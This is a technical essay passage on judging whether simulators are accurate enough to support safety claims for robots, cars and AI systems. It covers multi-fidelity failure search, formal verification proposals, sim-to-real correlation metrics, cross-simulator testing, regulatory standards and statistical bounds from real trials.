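Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for collisions between a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. A learning algorithm controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and its reward favoured the most likely way to cause a collision. Once it had found a collision in the low-fidelity simulator, the researchers started the high-fidelity simulator from a point in that run just before the impact. They let the algorithm find a collision from there, then moved the starting point earlier and repeated the process. If five starting points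 in a row produced no collision, they rejected the original failure as false. This often happened early, while the runs were still short, so rejecting a false failure took little computation.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Costly steps without a cheap search | Costly steps after a cheap search | Costly steps when reusing its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
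| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No model of the laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The search needed between 4.7% and 44.1% of the steps in the detailed simulator that a direct search took. Starting from the policy learned in the simpler simulator reduced the number further in these cases, but in others it prevented the algorithm from finding any failure. In the third case, the search took 112,000 steps in the simpler simulator to save about 26,000 in the detailed one, which reduces total compute only if a step in the simpler simulator takes less than about a quarter as much compute. In Nvidia's DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator, the method found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours.

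Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, used a chain of simulators to find good policies rather than failures. They require that a lower-fidelity simulator never undervalue an action by more than a set tolerance, so that the agent doesn't discard a good action before testing it at the next level. Their simplest simulator for a radio-controlled car met this condition by assuming the car followed every command perfectly. A more detailed simulator included wheel slip, and the top level was the real car. The agent moved up a level when it was confident it had found the best policy. If the car spun out on a tight turn, the agent passed that result to the simulator below and searched there for another policy.

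In a simple version of the task, the agent chose one radius and two speeds for a whole run. It needed fewer than half as many trials on the real car as a method that only moved up the chain. When it could choose a new radius and speed for each section of track, it needed 35% fewer trials than that method. Both methods reached lap times of about 3.7 seconds. The results are averages of three learning runs. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes a newer method that learns from a little data from the target environment and a large amount from simulation that takes little compute. The larger set of data helps to cancel random noise in the smaller one.

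A low-fidelity simulator is a reliable filter only if its errors overestimate rewards when the aim is to find good actions, or danger when the aim is to find failures. Cutler and colleagues' condition fails if the low-fidelity simulator omits an effect that makes an action more rewarding, including any effect that an agent could exploit. Koren and colleagues set no such condition, and they warn that some failures in the high-fidelity simulator may have no counterpart in the low-fidelity one. Concentrating on failures from the low-fidelity simulator could make these other failures harder to find.

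### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to obtain safety guarantees for advanced AI systems. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model should include every effect relevant to the specification and over-approximate these effects where feasible.

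"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, which needs none because the safety proof holds in every possible world. At level 1, the model is a neural network that simulates the world but that nobody can inspect. At level 3, it is a model of causes and probabilities, and experts have checked every part of it. At level 4, the model has been proved to be a valid simplification of physical laws. A system can combine levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker one of society.

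For human behaviour, they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. This covers what people might do but can make the model too cautious. A pedestrian standing a metre from the lane can step into it within half a second. If the model allows this at any moment, a car 20 m away at 20 m/s cannot stop in time even under full braking, so the verifier would reject normal driving on most streets with a pavement. The team could slow the car down, or assume that pedestrians rarely step out without warning, in which case the guarantee depends on that assumption being correct.

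*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to transfer the proofs to it. One of its examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. According to the essay, the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data on starting conditions, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of one brain.

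Another example in the essay is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification program to check the landing software for internal errors, but this gave no guarantee about the landing itself. According to one analysis cited in the essay, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Even with a valid proof about a machine, the owner would still have to establish that their machine matches the one in the proof.

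A commenter replied that the essay attacks a stronger claim than its opponents make, since they had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and answer that a model can include its own uncertainty and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weak, because an agent can succeed by observing and correcting its mistakes, while verification requires knowing the outcome in advance.

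Allowing for uncertainty weakens the guarantee over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety is multiplied by $1-\epsilon$ at each step, like the overlap in the simulation lemma. The value of $\epsilon$ has to come from measurements or judgement, because the proof doesn't provide it.

The essay's demand for complete simulation is too strong, since a covering model of a brake doesn't have to predict the motion of every molecule in the pads. But its limits must be true and narrow enough to be useful. Engineers can find limits for brakes that hold under stated conditions, but nobody knows comparable limits for the effects of an arbitrary DNA sequence on a human body. A model that allowed every conceivable effect would reject every sequence, and a list of known pathogens would miss new ones. The narrower guarantee is therefore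 more achievable, but it doesn't cover all of the danger that prompted the proposal.

Among later critics, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a range of methods but says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers "substantially over-claim". Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. That result concerns the hardest cases, and verification can still succeed on particular systems, as it did on the Fujitsu chip.

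The brake and robot experiments of 2026 put part of the proposal into practice by producing covering models of physical machines. Their guarantees are probabilities based on measurements, not proofs from physical laws, and the machines are far simpler than the systems Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind.

### Effects that no measurement excited

A model fitted to measurements does not cover an effect that none of the tests triggered. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that engineers can check coverage only for the samples they have and cannot prove it in general. The statistical guarantee does not remove this limit, because it applies only to runs under the same conditions as the tests.

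Suppose a team derives its deceleration range of 4 to 8 m/s² from thousands of single stops. On a long mountain descent, the brakes get much hotter than in any test, and the deceleration falls to 3 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car then needs up to 73 m to stop, 17 m more than the supposed worst case. Further single stops would raise the calculated coverage without revealing the problem. The team has to test a descent, or use its existing knowledge that heat weakens brakes to widen the range.

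The guarantee also stops holding if further training makes the policy brake later and harder than it did during the measurements, even if the car and the roads are unchanged.

Rowhammer is a more extreme case. Suppose an engineer had fitted a covering model of computer memory to ordinary programs, which open each row perhaps a few dozen times between refreshes. No bit would have flipped in any test, so the fitted model would not have allowed for flips. An attacker's program opens one row more than 100,000 times in the same interval. A model that let any bit flip at any moment would have covered the attack, but no program would be safe in it. To build a model that was both useful and safe, the engineer would have had to suspect that opening a row disturbs its neighbours, and test what happens when a program opens the same row repeatedly.

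## Testing whether the chosen detail is enough

A team that has built a simulator, whether a best-guess model or a covering one, still needs evidence that it includes enough physics to support the safety claim. The most direct test is to run the same policies in the simulator and in the real world and compare the results. But a simulator that misses a danger can still get an excellent score on several of the usual measures for this comparison.

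### Correlation between simulated and real success

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by how well it predicts the differences between policies. They put obstacles in a laboratory, scanned the room in 3D and loaded the scan into the simulator Habitat. Nine navigation policies then drove the same routes in Habitat and on a small wheeled robot, with 405 runs in each. If policy $i$ has a success rate of $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, the measure is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

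$$C = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(r_i - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}}$$

It is 1 if the plotted policies lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if the two success rates have no linear relationship.

With the settings from a 2019 public competition, the correlation was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The main cause was that simulated robots slid along walls they hit, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched something. Turning off sliding in the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844.

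That figure may be optimistic. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best correlation for the same nine policies. Choosing a simulator this way can introduce the same bias as choosing a policy by its simulated score, so the correlation might be weaker for new policies.

The simulated task also has to resemble the real one. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between results on real robots and results on a general set of simulated tasks. The correlation rose to 0.895 when the simulation copied the real experiments.

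### Ranking errors

Developers often use simulation to choose between policies, which only requires it to rank them correctly. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that the linear correlation between simulated and real performance can be low even when the ranking is perfect, if the relationship is curved. An ordinary rank correlation penalises swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping a good one with a bad one.

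For their simulator suite, SIMPLER, they introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each of $N$ policies, one finds the wrongly ordered partner whose real success rate differs most from its own, then averages those differences:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j}\ |r_i - r_j|\,w_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0.

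Neither measure is designed to find a single dangerous policy. Suppose a team has five policies for a delivery robot and counts a run as successful if the parcel arrives and the robot hits nobody. Policies A to D fail only by stopping and waiting. Policy E drives fast and brakes late. The simulator leaves out the brakes' delay, so in 20% of Policy E's runs the simulated robot stops just short of a person the real robot would hit.

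| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Real runs in which it hits someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| E | 90% | 70% | 20% |

The correlation is 0.96, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the MMRV is 0.04. These are good scores, but a team that releases the policy with the highest simulated success will release E. If the team added another five harmless policies that the simulator ranks correctly, the MMRV would fall to 0.02 without making E any safer.

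Correlating collision rates instead of success rates doesn't help, because the simulated collision rate is zero for all five policies and a correlation with a constant is undefined. The team needs to measure the real collision rate of the policy it intends to release. It should also report the simulator's largest overestimate, which is 20 percentage points, for policy E.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

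Some recent simulators rank policies much as real trials do. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural network that simulates the physical environment. The network's scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. Its correlations for opening and closing things were less certain because they were based on fewer real trials.

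The individual scores can still be far off. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were usually 7 to 14 points below real ones, although comparisons between policies gave the same results. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that the better of two policies in real trials also did better in simulation in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, one policy succeeded in 40% of real trials and 37.5% of simulated ones, while the other succeeded in 35% of real trials and 73.75% of simulated ones. The MMRV for this pair is only 0.05 because the real success rates differed by 5 points, even though the simulator overestimated the second policy's success rate by almost 39 points.

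*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with 1,115 trials on real robot arms, using five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The average correlation with the real results was 0.785 for a simulator called REALM but only 0.40 for SIMPLER, which had shown a strong correlation in its developers' own tests two years earlier. The policies, tasks and robot had all changed since then, so it is unclear which change caused the drop. With only five policies, a simulator with no predictive power would also reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

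The same study tests whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation as in reality, which is more useful for safety than another ranking. On the real arms, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by rearranged scenes. Of the three simulators, only REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, rearranged scenes hurt performance much more than unfamiliar objects did, so a team relying on it might focus on the less serious weakness.

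Briefly fine-tuning the policies in REALM raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. Fine-tuning may help developers compare policies, but it complicates a safety test because the fine-tuned policy is not the one the team plans to release.

Yang, Eppner and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) propose more informative measures of an individual policy in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They suggest measuring how far simulated and real motions diverge, and estimating the probability that real success exceeds a chosen threshold given the simulated result. That probability is close to what someone deciding on a release needs to know, but they left the experiments for later.

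### Better predictions and worse policies

Engineers often check a simulator by how accurately it predicts a robot's next movement, because this requires only recordings. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that this check can favour the wrong simulator. Singh audited a published neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. While a policy trains inside it, the network predicts 100 or more steps of 0.02 seconds each, using each prediction as the input for the next.

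Singh built a physics model of the robot in MuJoCo to stand in for reality, then trained copies of the published network on data from that model for another 5 to 320 steps. Singh trained two or three policies inside each of 18 copies, tested them in MuJoCo and scored how well they followed walking commands.

After extra training, all 18 copies of the network predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. But policies trained in 13 of the copies failed, and most of those policies fell over, while policies trained in the original network could walk. Twenty steps of extra training at the original learning rate were enough to cause this. The three copies with the smallest one-step error all produced failing policies, as did the three with the smallest eight-step error.

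This may be partly because errors build up over time and don't show in short predictions. At 100 steps ahead, only 2 of the 18 copies predicted better than the original. In a separate test on networks that Singh had trained from scratch, deleting 30% of the weights preserved 90% of the network's skill one step ahead but only 39% after 100 steps. After 368 steps, the reduced network did worse than a forecast that assumed the robot's last recorded state, including its speeds, would not change. A team that simplifies a simulator therefore needs to check it over as long a period as the policy will use it.

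Accurate predictions over more steps did not guarantee that a network would reproduce a policy's behavior either. One network, trained on 6 million steps of varied motion, predicted better than the original at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the original developers' walking policy inside it, the policy fell in 39% of runs, compared with only 1 of 80 runs in MuJoCo.

The audit also tested networks trained on data without failures, a 200-second recording of walking that the developers had released. Singh trained policies inside these networks and then ran them in MuJoCo, where they fell in all 80 runs. Inside the networks, at most 0.2% of 512 runs ended in a fall, so a safety test in any of them would have passed these policies. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a real fall, the networks predicted the fall in no more than 12% of cases.

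The most promising check was to run a trusted policy inside each simulator and see whether it still walked properly. In two versions of this check, the scores for the original and the 18 copies had rank correlations of about 0.8 with the quality of their policies. However, the check may only measure how far a copy has moved from the original network, and a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy.

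Singh is an independent researcher who worked mostly on a 2017 laptop. All the data were simulated, with MuJoCo in place of a real robot. All 18 copies came from one network, and the main planned comparisons between checks were inconclusive. The audit refutes the idea that better short-range predictions guarantee better policies, but it cannot show how often better predictions fail to produce better policies.

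### Accuracy for one policy and not another

A simulator's measured accuracy also depends on the policy that produced the measurements. The failed policies in Singh's first networks reached states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' policy did. The recorded data could not show whether the networks were accurate in those states.

In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in how a large retailer orders stock. In a year-long randomised trial, the retailer used a new ordering policy for some products and the old policy for the rest. The researchers simulated the new policy for every product, and the simulation matched reality better for the products actually ordered under that policy.

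This overstates the simulator's error for the other products, because for those the researchers compared a simulated new policy with a real old one. They acknowledge that the two policies would have behaved differently even in a perfect simulator. The result still shows that a comparison based on one policy's records cannot establish a simulator's accuracy for another.

In the same trial, accuracy depended heavily on the quantity measured. The simulator predicted the total stock arriving each week to within about 13%, but it explained only 24% of the variation in individual orders. Errors in single orders can cancel in the total. A traffic simulator could similarly predict the right number of near misses but place them at the wrong junctions.

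For a robot, these findings mean repeating the comparison whenever training changes the policy. An easier first step is to log the speeds, forces and temperatures that the new policy reaches and compare them with the validity range. If the policy goes outside that range, the earlier test results are out of date.

### The same test in two simulators

When real trials are too dangerous or too slow, testers can run the same scenario in a second simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, using two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The scene was deliberately simple, with one car on a straight road and one person crossing. A search program generated 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, and the researchers ran each set in the other. A scenario counted as unsafe if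 the car came dangerously close to the pedestrian and the system failed to detect them.

| Scenarios found in | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Someone who ran only the second comparison would have thought the simulators largely agreed. In the first comparison, the simulators disagreed in both directions, as 38 scenarios that were safe in PreScan became unsafe in Pro-SiVIC.

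When two simulators disagree, the details can show where to look for the cause. Of the 151 scenarios that were unsafe in PreScan but not in the other simulator, 106 changed because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, which suggests that the simulators model movement differently. In the other 45, they still came close but the system detected the pedestrian, so the simulated sensors may have differed. Borg and colleagues had no real trials to check which simulator was right. The only pattern common to both simulators was that every scenario with the car travelling at 72 km/h or more was unsafe.

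Later work used a second simulator during the search for failures. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures in a digital twin (a simulator built to copy a particular vehicle) better than either did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* reports that 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator recurred in all three simulators used in the study, compared with 70% of those found by searching in two at once.

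Overall agreement between simulators can be misleading because most scenarios are harmless. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared simple and detailed simulators for two automated driving systems and found that they agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, since both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When at least one simulator reported a failure, both did so only about 4% to 7% of the time.

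Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict in which scenarios a simple simulator and a detailed one would agree, then ran those scenarios only in the simple one. This method found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same amount of time. It works well for finding faults, but relying on it to declare a car safe is risky. In the two cases the researchers describe, between 16% and 20% of a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator failed in the detailed one.

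Disagreement between simulators is a warning sign. Testers can investigate it by adding the suspected detail to one simulator and rerunning the scenario. If the verdict changes, the detail matters to that scenario.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

None of these measures has a universal pass mark, because the accuracy a team needs depends on the decision. Engineers in other fields have turned this principle into formal standards. Under ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for medical devices, the user first states the question the model will help answer and defines the model's exact role in answering it, called the context of use. The user then assesses the risk of relying on the model by considering how much it influences the decision compared with other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision could cause.

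A simulator that is acceptable for one purpose can be unacceptable for another. If a carmaker uses a simulator only to choose which braking tests to run on a track, the model has little influence, because the track tests will decide whether the car passes. If the company instead relies on the simulator alone to show that the car stops for pedestrians, the model's influence and the possible harm are both high. V&V 40 then calls for stronger evidence, such as comparisons with measurements that closely match the intended use.

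NASA-STD-7009, first issued in 2008 and most recently revised in 2024, grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the wing. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the program was normally used for. The standard likewise considers a model's influence and the consequences of an error. Users also rate several aspects of credibility separately, including the quality of the input data, the comparison with reality and the treatment of uncertainty. Separate ratings make it harder for a strength in one area, such as carefully checked code, to hide a lack of relevant measurements.

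The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving applies similar ideas to cars. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must state the purpose and limits of its simulation tools and validate the tools against physical tests. The assessment covers the whole chain of tools, including the models of sensors and traffic.

The United Nations rules cover a wider area but were newer and not yet fully in effect in early December 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June. The rules are two texts under separate treaties. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, listed as number 185 in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of this regulation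 on 30 July. The treaty gives them six months to object, so the regulation had not yet entered into force.

The other text is a global technical regulation, which countries must write into their own law before it binds manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests and present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. They must also monitor the vehicles after release, which may reveal errors that the earlier tests missed.

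These frameworks make a team state its assumptions and show its evidence, but experts still have to judge whether the tests could have triggered every effect that matters.

### What real trials can add

Real trials include all the physics, even the parts that nobody has thought of, but a modest number of them can support only a modest claim. Suppose the true probability of failure is $p$ in each trial. The chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

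$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is known as the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The first row matches the office runs in which Spot reached its goal every time, and the second matches Jakobi's maze trials, but neither result would justify using a robot in a crowd.

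The trials must also be independent. Three hundred runs in one building on one afternoon share the same floor, lighting and battery, so they may amount to only a few trials of whatever varies between buildings. Singh admits to once treating 3,200 overlapping stretches of motion as independent when they came from only four. If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for 3,200 independent trials but 53% for four. If the team changes the policy after a failure, it has to start counting again.

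Real trials can do more when a team pairs them with simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of pairs to correct a large number of simulations. Let $f$ be the result of a simulated run and $y$ the result of a real run under the same conditions, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $N$ simulated runs and $n$ pairs, a simple version of their estimate of the real success rate is

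$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The second term measures how much the simulator overstates the policy's success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 96% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 50 pairs of simulated and real runs, it fails twice in simulation and six times in reality. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 88%.

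The precision of the estimate depends on whether the simulator fails where the real system does. If both simulated failures coincide with real ones, the standard error is about 3.9 points, compared with 4.6 points from the 50 real trials alone. If neither coincides, the standard error rises to 5.6 points, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator. Comparing average success rates can't distinguish these cases, because neither the simulated rate nor the real rate differs between them.

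In experiments by Badithela and colleagues, the pairing reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The method assumes that the team draws test conditions at random from those the robot will meet in use.

Pairing cannot get around the rule of three for rare failures. A real failure either shows up in the matching simulation or does not, so

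$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{simulation passes, reality fails})$$

Suppose a million simulated runs produce no failures, and the simulator agrees with reality in all 300 paired trials. The first term is then at most about 3 in a million, but the second could still be as high as 1%. Another million simulated runs would not usefully lower that 1% limit. To lower it, the team needs more real trials or a physical argument that the simulator cannot miss a failure, such as a covering model whose limits the team has good reason to trust.

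Engineers can reduce the number of trials they need by testing conditions they suspect cause failures. Suppose they suspect overheated brakes and know that brakes overheat in 1% of stops. If they ran 30 independent stops with overheated brakes and saw no failures, they could put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate under that condition. Overheated brakes could then cause a failure in at most about 0.1% of all stops. Reaching the same bound with randomly chosen stops would take about 3,000 trials.
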